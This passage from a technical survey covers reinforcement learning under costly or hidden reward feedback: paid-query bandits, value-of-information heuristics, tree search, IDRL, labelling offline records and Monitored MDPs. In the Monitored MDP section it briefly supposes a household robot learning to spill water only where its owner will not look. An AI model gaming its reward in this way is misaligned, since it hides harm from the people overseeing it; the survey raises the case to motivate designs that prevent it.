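$$\frac{\Delta + c}{\Delta^2}.$$

With no fee, this term is 1/Δ, as in an ordinary bandit. Raising the fee c from 0 to 1 increases it from 10 to 110 for a gap of 0.1, but only from 2 to 6 for a gap of 0.5. The best arm also adds a term, because the learner has to pay to confirm that it is the best.

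### Why familiar exploration methods never query

Several standard exploration methods fail completely in this setting. *Optimism* assumes that each uncertain reward is as high as the evidence plausibly allows and makes the best plan under that assumption. *Thompson sampling* draws one candidate from the posterior and plans as if it were true. Both methods work in ordinary bandits because they send the learner to uncertain arms, where it sees the reward automatically.

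Each method plans for a world whose rewards it treats as known. When queries carry a fee c, a query in such a world lowers the reward by c and reveals nothing new, so the plan never includes one. On the fork, Thompson sampling might draw the candidate in which only L is good. It would then go to L without querying, because the reward there in that candidate is 1, and querying would reduce it to 1 − c. Since it never queries, its posterior never changes. It draws from the same four candidates in every episode, and its expected total reward is 5.

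Q-learning fails for a similar reason. If "go to L and query" and "go to L without querying" are separate actions, they lead to the same place and earn the same reward, but querying subtracts c from the agent's return. Schulze and Evans point out that the learner therefore comes to avoid querying in every state.

A learner can still use one of these methods to choose its actions, but it needs a separate rule for when to query. Ideally, it would query whenever the value of information exceeds c. Krueger and colleagues note that when rewards are 0 or 1, a program can find the best plan exactly by working backwards through every set of results the learner might have seen. The number of these sets grows as n^(2K) for K arms and n rounds. With six arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10^48, so in practice the learner needs an approximation.

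### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

The simplest approximation estimates how much one more query would improve the learner's next choice. This estimate is often zero, even when several queries together would be valuable.

Suppose a known treatment works for 70% of patients, and 1,000 patients are left to treat. A new treatment works for some unknown share of them, and every share is equally plausible at first. By the (w + 1)/(n + 2) rule, the estimate for the new treatment starts at 1/2. One success raises it to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, and a failure lowers it. The doctors would return to the known treatment after either result, so the query has zero value in a one-step calculation and isn't worth any query cost.

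Two successes, which occur with probability 1/3, would raise the estimate to 3/4. There would then be about 50 extra successes among the remaining 998 patients. A plan to query up to two patients and give up after any failure therefore gains about 16.6 successes on average. After subtracting the expected loss from trial patients who would have done better on the known treatment, the plan is worthwhile whenever a query costs less than about 10.9 successes.

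Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, describe the general problem. Each extra measurement can be worth more than the one before it, and diminishing returns may set in only after many measurements. When there are many identical alternatives, ignoring some of them is often better than spreading a fixed number of measurements evenly across them all.

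One-step estimates can make a learner stop querying too early, but not too late. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) studies a decision-maker who can pay for evidence before a single final choice. It proves that whenever the one-step rule buys another piece of evidence, the optimal policy does too, and that the expected number of purchases under that policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The same argument works on the fork, where full knowledge from the start is worth 2.5, so an optimal learner makes at most 2.5/c queries on average.

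An *index rule* gives each arm a score based only on that arm's own record and queries the arm with the highest score. Index rules are optimal in some ordinary bandits, but Hay and colleagues give a counterexample for when evidence has a cost. The first arm is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability, and finding out the value of either costs 0.2. A third arm has a known value. If that value is 0, it is best to query the first arm first, for an expected net value of 1.05 compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If it is 1, it is best to start with the second arm, for 1.20 compared with 1.14. The two uncertain arms are the same in both cases, so no score that depends only on an arm's own record can give the right order in both.

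### Query first, then stop for good

In a bandit, the best plan can put all the learner's queries at the beginning. Krueger and colleagues' intuition is that a round without a query leaves the learner with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it. A query that wasn't worth c before that round therefore can't be worth c after it.

Schur and colleagues prove that no policy can beat this pattern. They start with any policy that mixes queried and unqueried rounds, and move all the queried rounds to the front in their original order. The learner still sees the same rewards with the same probabilities, because the arms don't change over time and the learner got no information from the unqueried rounds. They then pick one of the unqueried actions at random and repeat it until the end. On average, this earns as much as the original sequence of unqueried actions.

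The learner therefore needs to decide only when to stop. Tucker and colleagues have a simple method, Fixed-N, which runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, pays for the first N rewards, and then continues without paying. If the algorithm's regret after N rounds is at most A√N for some constant A, and its average loss per round doesn't get worse after the queries stop, the total regret over T rounds is at most

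$$cN + \frac{TA}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \quad N = \left(\frac{TA}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With a million rounds and A = c = 1, the learner should pay to see the reward about 6,300 times, which gives a bound of about 18,900. The bound matches the n^(2/3) rate, but the method pays for as many observations on easy problems as on hard ones.

The proof assumes that every round offers the same choice. If a website shows different articles to different visitors, for example, a new kind of visitor can make a query worthwhile again. Tucker and colleagues propose querying only when the answer would lower an upper bound on the remaining regret by more than c. They tested this rule on records from Yahoo's front page with fees of 0.01 and 0.1. Even after paying its fees, the rule did as well as a linear model trained on all the data for free. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual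 bandits with paid observations* (2025) also addresses such problems, and bounds the fees separately from the lost reward.

### Free looks and very expensive looks

At c = 0, the learner can query the reward in every round, and the regret formula becomes that of an ordinary bandit. In the Fixed-N formula, N exceeds T as c approaches zero, so the learner queries in every round and its regret is at most A√T. On the fork, a learner with free queries expects 7.25, the same as under full observation.

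When c is much larger than the gaps between the arms, the fees make up most of the regret from querying. If the arms are worth 0.8 and 0.2 and the fee is 50, each query of the better arm adds 50 to the regret and each query of the worse one adds 50.6. The learner should therefore choose which arm to query almost entirely by how much it expects to learn. This is *best-arm identification*, where the aim is to end up with the right arm and the rewards collected along the way hardly matter. If c is higher still, the learner should never query and should pick the arm with the highest expected reward under its prior.

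The learner should behave differently in the two limits. A good ordinary bandit algorithm soon stops pulling arms that look bad, so it gathers little evidence about them and is more likely to commit to the wrong arm. At moderate query costs, the learner has to balance the reward it collects while querying against how reliably it chooses the best arm at the end.

### The mind-changing cost heuristic

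To decide when to stop, Krueger and colleagues estimate what it would cost the learner to change its mind. Let m̂ be an estimate of how many queries in a row it would take to make the second-best arm look as good as the best one. The learner queries only if

$$c\,\hat{m} < \alpha\,\widehat{\text{Regret}}_n(\hat{\imath})$$

where the right-hand side is the expected regret of committing now to the arm that looks best, multiplied by a constant α. While the condition holds, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the arms. Once it fails, the learner commits.

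For m̂ they use

$$\hat{m} = \max\left\{1,\ \left\lceil 2\min_i\left((T_i+1)\,\hat{\Delta}_i\right)^2\right\rceil\right\}$$

where T is the number of observed pulls of arm i and Δ̂ is how far its estimated mean falls short of the best. For example, if the closest rival has nine observed pulls and an estimated gap of 0.2, m̂ is 2 × (10 × 0.2)² = 8. At c = 2, the learner would go on querying only if α times the expected regret of committing exceeded 16. Because the estimate covers a series of queries, it avoids the one-step error.

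On the fork, the two endpoints look equally good at first, so m̂ is 1. Committing without a query has an expected regret of 2.5, so with α = 1 the heuristic queries whenever c is below 2.5. The correct threshold is 2.25. The heuristic slightly overestimates the query's value because it doesn't account for the learner having to choose its first endpoint blindly. After the query, the regret of committing is zero, so the heuristic stops querying at the right time.

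Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds with fees of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best rival, but it was more robust to changes in the fee. Some rivals sometimes did badly because they ignored the fee. Tucker and colleagues later compared the heuristic with their own methods on two-armed bandits. It stopped earlier and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm. This did little harm when the gap between the arms was small or the run was short, but their upper-bound rule did better with larger gaps and longer runs. The heuristic also did better than Fixed-N at high fees, but not at fees of 1 or less.

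### Which states to query

With more than one state, the learner also has to decide where to query. It doesn't need to query unavoidable states, like the starting position in chess. It can also find out where its actions lead without paying, since the fee applies only to rewards. It may therefore do best to explore the layout first and query later, so the bandit advice to query at the beginning doesn't carry over.

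Krueger and colleagues tried two approaches. The first picks one number N and queries every action in every state on its first N visits. To choose N, the agent simulates its own performance in environments drawn from its posterior. The second gives each state s and action a its own number of queries:

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}[R(s,a)]}{c}$$

Here E is the number of episodes left and k is a constant that controls how eager the agent is to query. VOI is the value, per episode, of knowing that reward exactly. The agent estimates it by comparing an informed agent with an ignorant one, and the paper has two versions of this comparison:

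- *Greedy VOI* compares the current agent with the same agent after it has learned this one reward.
- *Omniscient VOI* compares an agent that knows every reward except this one with an agent that knows them all.

In the fork, greedy and omniscient VOI can lead to different queries. An agent that knows only L's reward expects 0.75 per episode and one that knows neither reward expects 0.5, so the greedy VOI of L is 0.25. With k = 1 and ten episodes, N = 2.5/c, and the learner queries L at least once if c is at most 2.5. If it recalculates after the first query, the VOI is zero everywhere and it stops. The omniscient VOI of L is zero from the start, because an agent that already knows R's reward goes to R if it is good and tries L if R is worthless, whatever L's reward is. The same is true of R, so a learner that used omniscient VOI would never query either endpoint.

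Both versions also leave out the cost of reaching a state, and they assign a query the value of knowing the reward exactly, even though it may return only one noisy sample.

The main experiments ran for 4,096 episodes at c = 1 and c = 10, in three small environments whose layout the agent knew. One was a chain of 10 states with a reward only at the end. Another was the long-Y on which the fork is based, also of length 10. The third was a 4×4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal. Two baselines used a fixed, hand-tuned limit based on 25 queries for each state and action.

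The VOI methods did better on the long-Y, where they avoided paying to see the rewards of unavoidable states. The simulation methods did better on the chain, and the grid gave similar results. On the chain, the VOI methods earned more reward but made so many queries that the cost outweighed the gain. They also made relatively few of their queries in the early episodes, when the answers would have been useful for longest.

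At c = 10, an agent that never queried did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the task and an optimistic prior over the rewards. They did not consider the experiments a rigorous test of the algorithms. They also used k = 1 throughout, although a smaller value might have prevented the excess queries.

### Planning queries with tree search

Schulze and Evans tried more directly to approximate the best possible plan. They split each action into two, one with a query and one without, and treated the learner's beliefs as part of its state. A reward changes these beliefs only if the learner queries it. This turns the problem into a very large but otherwise ordinary Markov decision process, whose best policy automatically accounts for the value of information.

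To search it, they use *Monte-Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures and spends more time on the branches that have gone well. An existing algorithm, BAMCP, does this for Bayesian learners and would find the best plan given unlimited simulations, but in practice it queried far too little. Beyond the part of the tree it had explored, it simulated the future with a simple policy that didn't use anything learned in the simulation. Simulated queries therefore seemed to bring a penalty and no benefit, so BAMCP rarely made real ones. The simple policy learned only from real queries, so it stayed poor.

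BAMCP++ modifies BAMCP by putting a small Q-learner inside each simulation, so that it can learn from simulated rewards and exploit them. It also averages several simulations before deciding which branches to explore. On a bandit with arms worth 0.2 and 0.8 and a query fee of 0.5, BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. With more than about 15 rounds, BAMCP++ came close to the score of an agent that always pulls the best arm and pays for three queries. With 12 rounds, a perfect planner would still query, but BAMCP++ did not detect the benefit. In such a short run, a query is worth its fee only if the learner makes almost no mistakes afterwards, and this happens in few simulated futures.

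Schulze and Evans then used two kinds of fork. *Late Fork* has a corridor followed by a choice, like the fork here. *Early Fork* starts with the choice, and the rewards along both branches matter because the learner can avoid either one. They compared BAMCP++ with a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic and with *First-N*, which queries each action in each state on its first N visits. The fee was 0.5, and the best possible total in each fork equals the number of episodes.

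| Environment | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments (average) | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

Tree search did best on the random environments and the shorter runs. It fell behind on longer runs, most clearly in the last row, where it had to plan over 250 steps with the same number of simulations per step. First-N wasted queries, but a long run gave it time to make up for them. First-N also benefited from the choice of environments, since all their rewards were 0 or 1 and needed similar numbers of samples. If some rewards had been far noisier than others, no single N would have suited them all.

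The extra computation isn't always worthwhile. Tucker and colleagues, in their *Supplementary Material* (2023), repeated the bandit test and found that the mind-changing cost heuristic beat BAMCP++. The heuristic came close to the same three-query benchmark in shorter runs, where BAMCP++ still performed at chance. The advantage of tree search is therefore clearest in small problems with several states, where a learner can make fewer queries by choosing the states in which to query.

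### Learning about an expensive arm from a cheap one

Most of these methods assume that the fee is the same for every arm and that the arms are unrelated. Schur and colleagues drop both assumptions. In one of their examples, people check an AI system's output, and a short factual answer is cheap to evaluate but a long proof or legal argument is expensive. If the arms' rewards are correlated, the learner can pay to look at a cheap arm and use the result to update its estimate of an expensive one.

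In the earlier example of two restaurants with the same owner, the correlation was 0.8 and each variance started at 1. If seeing the score of a meal costs 1 at the first restaurant and 20 at the second, one query at the second would cut the variance of the second's estimate to 0.5. Four queries at the first would cut that same variance to about 0.49 for a fifth of the price, though no number of queries at the first could bring it below 0.36.

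Schur and colleagues' algorithm compares each arm's possible advantage with its fee, and stops when no other arm's advantage could justify paying. In simulations with correlated arms, raising the highest fees barely changed the algorithm's regret but increased that of earlier methods. The comparison somewhat favors the new algorithm, because the earlier methods assume a single fee, which the researchers set to the highest of any arm. For independent arms, they prove that their worst-case bound is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Whether this also holds for correlated arms is an open question, because it is hard to bound how much cheap arms can reveal about expensive ones.

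## Asking about any state: which queries are worth making

A learner that can ask about any state doesn't have to go there first. On the fork, it can ask about L before the first episode. If the answer is 1, it goes to L in all ten episodes and earns 10. If the answer is 0, it goes to R every time, which is worth 1/2 per episode on average, and it expects 5. Its expected total is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 5 - c = 7.5 - c.$$

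The current-state query gave 7.25 − c. The 0.25 difference comes from the first episode, where a learner that must visit an endpoint before asking earns 1/2 on average and one that has already asked earns 3/4.

The value of information rises from 2.25 to 2.5, the most that full knowledge could add. With H episodes left, a query that can ask about any state is worth H/4, compared with (H − 1)/4 for a query limited to the current state. At c = 1, it is therefore worth making when at least five episodes remain, rather than six. In the last episode, it is still worth 1/4, while a current-state query is worth nothing because it comes too late.

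Any-state queries also help when the environment changes. In the earlier landslide example, a learner that had never seen R settled for the new endpoint M and earned 0.6, while one that knew R's reward expected 0.8. Asking about R before the last episode is therefore worth 0.2.

### Learning enough to choose

With thousands of states and a limited number of questions, the learner has to choose which states to ask about. Always asking where the reward is most uncertain can waste queries. On the fork, the learner needs two queries to learn the whole reward function but only one to choose well.

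*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for a learner that asks an expert for demonstrations. Once the learner knows which of two actions in a state leads to a higher return, it can choose between them, and knowing the rewards there more precisely may not help.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It can take only four steps, and more food is always better, so only two routes could be best. Both routes collect the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn, which takes two queries instead of four.

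Looking for the highest single reward can also mislead. In another environment, the agent chooses between two paths and then drifts back and forth randomly along the chosen path. Rewards on one path rise from 0.26 to 0.91 and average about 0.62, while every state on the other is worth 0.8. A learner that looks only for the best state will not discover that the second path is better.

### Queries that separate the best policies

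Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), the method that Lindner and colleagues propose, scores a query by how much it helps to compare policies. Let f^π(s) be the expected discounted number of visits that policy π makes to state s. The difference in return between two policies is then

$$G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2) = \sum_s \left(f^{\pi_1}(s) - f^{\pi_2}(s)\right) r(s).$$

A state that both policies visit equally often drops out of the sum, whatever its reward.

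The method works most simply with *linear reward queries*, whose answers have the form

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\, r(s_j) + \varepsilon$$

where the c's are weights, not query costs, and ε is Gaussian noise. A single-state query is the case with N = 1 and a weight of 1. If the query covers several states and every weight is 1, the answer is the total reward of a stretch of behaviour. Weights of 1 and −1 give a comparison of two states.

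People asked to compare two states, a and b, usually say only which one they prefer. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lindner and colleagues model this as an answer of 1 with probability (1 + r(a) − r(b))/2 and −1 otherwise. If the rewards are 0.8 for a and 0.4 for b, the person chooses a 70% of the time, and the average answer is 0.4, the true difference in reward.

On the fork, an exact comparison of L and R would be worth 2.5, as much as a single-state query. But if the two were equal, the learner wouldn't know whether both were good or both were worthless, which would matter if it could also go to M.

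IDRL repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find the best policy for each. These policies are the candidates.
2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Make the query that would reduce this uncertainty most.
4. Update the posterior with the answer.

The first step uses Thompson sampling only to propose policies, and a separate rule chooses the queries. A learner that chose its actions directly by Thompson sampling would never make a query. Once the learner stops asking, it follows the best policy for its mean estimate of the rewards.

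If the learner's beliefs about rewards are Gaussian, they stay Gaussian after a linear query, and the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the answer. The learner can therefore compare queries before making any. Suppose that in a version of the fork, answers are exact and the learner's beliefs about the rewards are independent, with a variance of 4 for one corridor state and 1 for each endpoint. A learner trying to learn the reward function queries the corridor state first. But the corridor's reward doesn't affect the difference in return between going to L and going to R, which has a variance of 2. Querying either endpoint reduces that variance to 1, so IDRL queries an endpoint.

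The method does not penalize queries. It stops after a fixed number of them or when a convergence test is met. On the original fork, it may also make one unnecessary query. After finding L good, it can sample a reward function in which R is equally good, break the tie in favour of R, and then ask about R to compare the two. A learner that incurs a penalty of c per query still has to check whether any answer could change its choice.

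### How much the choice of queries saves

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with answers that a program computed from a hidden reward function. In 10×10 grids with 20 objects of ten types, it found better policies than its rivals from the same limited number of single-state queries. The clearest published numbers come from a harder task, in which a simulated robot must move along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. Each query asks for a rating of a short clip of behaviour. This was the regret after 20 queries:

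| How the learner chose its queries | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn most about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| To find the highest reward | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries to learn the whole reward function worked no better than choosing them at random. IDRL first queried clips near the robot's starting position, then other clips as its policy improved. The reward function it learned was not necessarily more accurate overall.

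IDRL needed fewer queries but more computing time. It took about 40 hours on the corridor tasks, compared with two or three for the other methods, because it had to keep finding new candidate policies. Its advantage also varied between tasks. In a small driving simulation, IDRL was only slightly better than a method that chose queries to learn as much as possible about the rewards. A version with neural networks learned faster on average across eight standard movement tasks, using 1,400 comparisons each, but did worse than random queries on a few of them.

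*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for simulated preferences. Reaching a 10% error rate took 958 answers with random queries, 563 with queries chosen for their information content, and 413 with a rule called Boundary Lookahead. But the information-based rule lost its advantage as the number of reward features grew, and with the most features it needed more queries than random choice.

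### Exploring first and asking later

IDRL has no guarantee on how many queries it will need. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove such a guarantee for a learner that separates exploration from querying. In their setting, each action in each state is either good (1) or bad (0), and a teacher asked to judge one answers correctly with probability above 1/2.

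The agent first explores without seeing any rewards. It gives itself a bonus for going where it has little experience, so that its record covers the environment well. It then picks state-action pairs from this record to ask the teacher about. Each time, it chooses the pair for which the predictions of the still-plausible models of the teacher's answers differ most. The picks don't depend on the answers, so the teacher can receive the whole list at once. Finally, the agent fits a model to the answers, rounds its predictions to good or bad, and plans a policy using the transitions it recorded earlier.

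With high probability, the policy falls short of the best one by at most ε, and the number of queries is at most about

$$\frac{H \cdot \dim_R^2}{\Delta^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and Δ is a margin such that the teacher is right with probability above 1/2 + Δ on every pair. The dimension dim_R measures how complicated the teacher's answers can be. Its main ingredient is the length of the longest list of pairs in which the earlier answers never settle the next one. If the answers depend on a weighted sum of d known features, it is of order d, however many states there are.

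For standard algorithms, Kong and Yang give a lower bound on the number of rewards they must see, of order

$$\frac{\max\{\dim_R, \dim_P\}^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where dim_P measures the complexity of the transitions. Halving ε multiplies this bound by four, but leaves the main term of the new one unchanged.

The new bound doesn't contain ε because of the assumptions about the answers. When every reward is 0 or 1 and the teacher is more likely to answer correctly than incorrectly by a fixed margin, a limited number of answers is enough to get all the recorded rewards exactly right, so the same reward function works for any ε. Kong and Yang extend the argument to rewards with several evenly spaced values. If rewards could take any value, the learner would need finer estimates as ε shrank, which would normally require more queries.

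The transitions do not affect this count because it leaves out exploration. The agent still needs more experience to reach a smaller ε, with the number of episodes growing roughly as 1/ε². A standard algorithm receives a reward at every step, so its count includes many rewards it did not need. The comparison therefore shows how much less feedback an agent can use by not asking at every step, but reveals little about the total effort of learning.

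The bound also assumes that the agent knows a family of models that includes the teacher's true pattern of answers. If the states have nothing in common, as on the fork, that family must allow any combination of rewards. Its dimension then grows with the number of state-action pairs, which makes the guarantee much less useful.

In a small simulation whose rewards had such a structure, the method needed about 70 queries to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while a learner that didn't choose its queries needed about 200. To come within 0.01 with Δ = 0.05, the method used about 150 queries and 2,000 steps in the environment.

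### Labelling part of a fixed record

Sometimes the learner can't explore and has only a record of past behaviour without rewards. *Which Rewards Matter?* studies which B states to label in such a record. The learner sets every missing reward to zero (or to the lowest possible reward) and then runs Q-learning on the completed record.

The study compares several rules that use only the record and the labels so far. *Visitation* sampling favours the states that appear most often, and *uniform* sampling gives every state the same chance. *Guided* sampling starts like visitation and gradually shifts towards states that lead to the one with the highest estimated value. For comparison, the researchers also searched for the best possible set of B states. With labels for 30% of the states, the average returns were:

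| Environment | Best set | Guided | Visitation | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph: two rows of nodes with a reward at every step | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Tree: branching paths, where 15% of moves go the wrong way | 17.8 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| CliffWalk: a route beside a cliff with a large penalty | −84 | −370 | −463 | −1,275 |
| TwoRooms: a goal in the second room, through a narrow gap | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

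A few well-chosen labels are often nearly as good as a full set. On Tree, labeling the best 10% of states gave a return of 17.1, compared with 17.8 for the best 30%. Finding those states without help is much harder, and no simple rule was best everywhere. Uniform sampling did badly near the cliff but did best in TwoRooms, where the record contains few visits to the gap between the rooms. Near the cliff, relearning the policy after each label and sampling from the states the new policy would visit raised the return of visitation sampling from −463 to −93.

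Finding the exact best set of states to label is impractical beyond small problems. With 50 states and 25 labels, there are about 10^14 sets to try. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever state improves the policy most, would need at most 1,250 trials, and it matched the best set in all six small environments. But each trial requires measuring the resulting policy's true performance, and labelling all 50 states would take only 50 answers. The search therefore makes most sense as a benchmark, or when the same choice of states will be useful again. The chosen sets carried over to records that slightly different policies had collected.

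The best sets included states along the best path, often starting with the goal. Where moves could go wrong, they also included nearby states, from which the agent could return to the path. States with large penalties received labels early.

Some of this depends on filling the gaps with zeros. A learner that does so treats an unlabelled cliff as harmless, so the cliff needs a label to keep the learner away. In four simplified Atari games, fewer than 10% of states had a non-zero reward, and labelling only those was equivalent to labelling everything. On the fork, zero is a poor guess for an endpoint with an even chance of being good. Suppose the learner labels L, fills in 0 for R and breaks ties at random. If L is worthless, the two endpoints are tied, and the learner still goes to L half the time. Its expected total before the fee is 5 + 1.25 = 6.25, compared with 7.5 if it fills in R's average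 of 1/2.

Labels also cannot make up for missing experience. In one record of play from a simplified version of Breakout, an expert chose 30% of the moves and the rest were random. This record gave a score of 16.3 with 15% of its states labelled and 17.8 with all of them labelled. A record of expert moves alone covered about a seventh as many states and gave a score of 5.6 even with every state labelled.

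*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* gives a theoretical reason to favour the best path. Its learner fits a reward model to the labels and deliberately estimates rewards on the low side. Under assumptions that make rewards and transitions linear in known features, the return it loses is, with high probability, at most

$$\Gamma + \frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sigma(s,a)^2\right]}.$$

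The term Γ depends only on the recorded transitions, so labels can't reduce it. In the other term, σ is the reward model's uncertainty and α sets how cautious the estimates are. The average covers only states and actions that the optimal policy visits. Uncertainty elsewhere does little harm, because low estimates give the learner no incentive to go there.

The learner doesn't know the best policy in advance, so the proposed method uses its current policy as a guide. It labels uncertain states from which it can reach states that currently look valuable. This can go wrong early, when the reward model is still poor and the wrong states look valuable.

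### Choosing tasks instead of states

Lindner and colleagues note that IDRL aims to find a good policy in one environment and might not be the best way to learn rewards that transfer to others. A learner that expects its environment to change has more reason to learn the whole reward function. It can do this by choosing tasks for a person to demonstrate instead of asking about states.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person whose private rewards, such as one for courtesy to pedestrians when driving, stay the same from task to task. Each task adds its own known reward, such as one for parking the car. One demonstration can never identify the private rewards, because infinitely many reward functions would produce the same behaviour. Adding the same number to every state's reward never changes behaviour in any task, so the researchers set the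 reward of one reference state to zero.

If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the other rewards by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In every state, the person may stay or leave for the reference state. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and sees which option the person takes. Suppose a state's private reward is 0.3, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With no bonus the person stays, so the reward is at least 0. With a penalty of 0.5 the person leaves, so the reward is at most 0.5. With a penalty of 0.25 the person stays, so the reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. Seven demonstrations determine the reward to within 0.01.

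The learner can do this for all states at once, so the number of demonstrations needed for an accuracy of ε grows only as log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states. But each demonstration shows what the person would do from every state. With 1,000 states, that is about 1,000 yes-or-no answers, so one demonstration isn't comparable to a single query.

Usually the learner can't invent its tasks. In a second version, tasks arrive in any order, and the learner proposes a policy for each. The person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around all the reward functions that still fit the demonstrations, and bases its proposals on the one at the centre. Each such mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a new one around the rest. With d unknown rewards, the learner makes at most on the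 order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. No method can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε).

This limit holds even if the learner never identifies the reward function. If the same task repeats, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes without learning anything about states the task leaves out.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose only from a fixed set of environments. The learner picks the one where a demonstration would be most informative. It needed substantially fewer demonstrations than a learner that didn't choose. The rewards it inferred also carried over to new environments, except for errors in parts of the reward that the available environments could not reveal. The study covers only small environments with linear rewards.

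### Answers about hypothetical states

One objection to any-state queries is that people may judge situations badly from a description alone. Krueger and colleagues excluded such queries for this reason.

The fork shows how little error it takes to remove the advantage of asking early. Suppose answers about an endpoint nobody has visited are right with probability q, and answers on the spot are always right. If the person calls L good, the learner goes there and earns q per episode on average. If the person calls it bad, the learner goes to R and earns 1/2. Over ten episodes it expects

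$$10\left(\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) - c = 5q + 2.5 - c.$$

This exceeds the 7.25 − c of a current-state query only if q is above 0.95.

The learner can still handle random errors if it can ask more questions. In Kong and Yang's bound, a teacher who is right 80% of the time has a margin Δ of 0.3, and one who is right 55% of the time has a margin of 0.05, so the less reliable teacher may have to answer 36 times as many questions. In their simulations, with a fixed number of queries, the policy's average error rose from 0.005 to 0.05 when Δ fell from 0.1 to 0.02.

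A misleading description is a more serious problem, because it can lead everyone to the same wrong answer. Kong and Yang define the correct reward as the answer the teacher gives more than half the time, so their method would learn the wrong reward, and asking again wouldn't help. The experiments with IDRL, reward-free exploration and labelled records can't show how common such mistakes are, since all of them used simulated teachers or rewards taken directly from the environment.

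Most of these methods, however, don't need hypothetical states. Kong and Yang's agent asks only about state-action pairs it has visited, and *Which Rewards Matter?* labels only recorded states. Many of IDRL's queries show clips of behaviour the agent produced in a simulator. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has its agent wait until an episode ends, then ask about the moments where it was least certain. A person watching a recording may still miss something, but has more information than a written description would give.

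On the fork, asking only about visited endpoints loses 0.25 in reward, however many episodes there are. With H episodes, a hypothetical question is better than a reliable answer at the endpoint only if its accuracy q exceeds 1 − 1/(2H). This threshold is 99.5% for 100 episodes and 50% for one. With only one episode, an answer at the endpoint comes too late to use, while any answer better than a coin toss helps if it comes before the trip.

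## Rewards that are hidden some or all of the time

In the settings so far, a learner could always see a reward by visiting the state or by asking for it. A household robot that learns from its owner's reactions and from sensors around the home may not be able to do either. If it spills water in a room with no sensor while the owner is out, it gets no feedback, even though the owner would mind just as much.

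*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models such problems by adding a second process to the environment, the *monitor*, which determines whether the learner sees the reward the environment produces.

### The monitor

The monitor has its own states and actions. At each step, the learner sees the environment's state and the monitor's state sᵐ, and chooses an action for the environment and an action aᵐ for the monitor. The environment produces a reward rᵉ as usual, but the learner sees only a *proxy reward*

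$$\hat{r}_t \sim M(r^e_t,\, s^m_t,\, a^m_t)$$

where M is the monitor function. The proxy is either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that no reward is visible. The monitor also gives a reward rᵐ of its own, which the learner always sees. It can be negative, for example if a sensor uses power. The monitor's next state can depend on what happens in the environment, so the robot may change what it sees by walking into a room with a camera.

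The learner tries to maximize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\left(r^e_t + r^m_t\right)$$

which contains the true reward rᵉ and not the proxy. The robot therefore gains nothing by spilling water where nobody can see it. Parisi and colleagues considered treating the owner's reaction as a delayed reward instead, since the owner will eventually come home to a wet floor. But the water may dry first, or the robot may learn to spill it only where the owner won't look.

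Several earlier protocols are special cases:

| Setting | Monitor's states | Monitor's actions | Visible reward | Monitor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | One | One | Every step | 0 |
| Current-state query | One | Ask or don't ask | Only after asking | −c after asking, otherwise 0 |
| Button | On or off | None; the learner presses a button in the environment | While the monitor is on | Negative while the monitor is on |
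| Unreliable sensor | One | One | With probability ρ | 0 |
| Never-seen rewards | Any | Any | Never | Any |

An any-state query doesn't fit the definition directly, because the monitor reports only on the current step.

The unreliable sensor is easy to add to the fork. Suppose that each visit to an endpoint reveals its reward with probability ρ. The learner can keep going to L until it sees the reward there, then stay or switch as before. Until then it earns 1/2 per episode on average, and afterwards 3/4. Over ten episodes it expects

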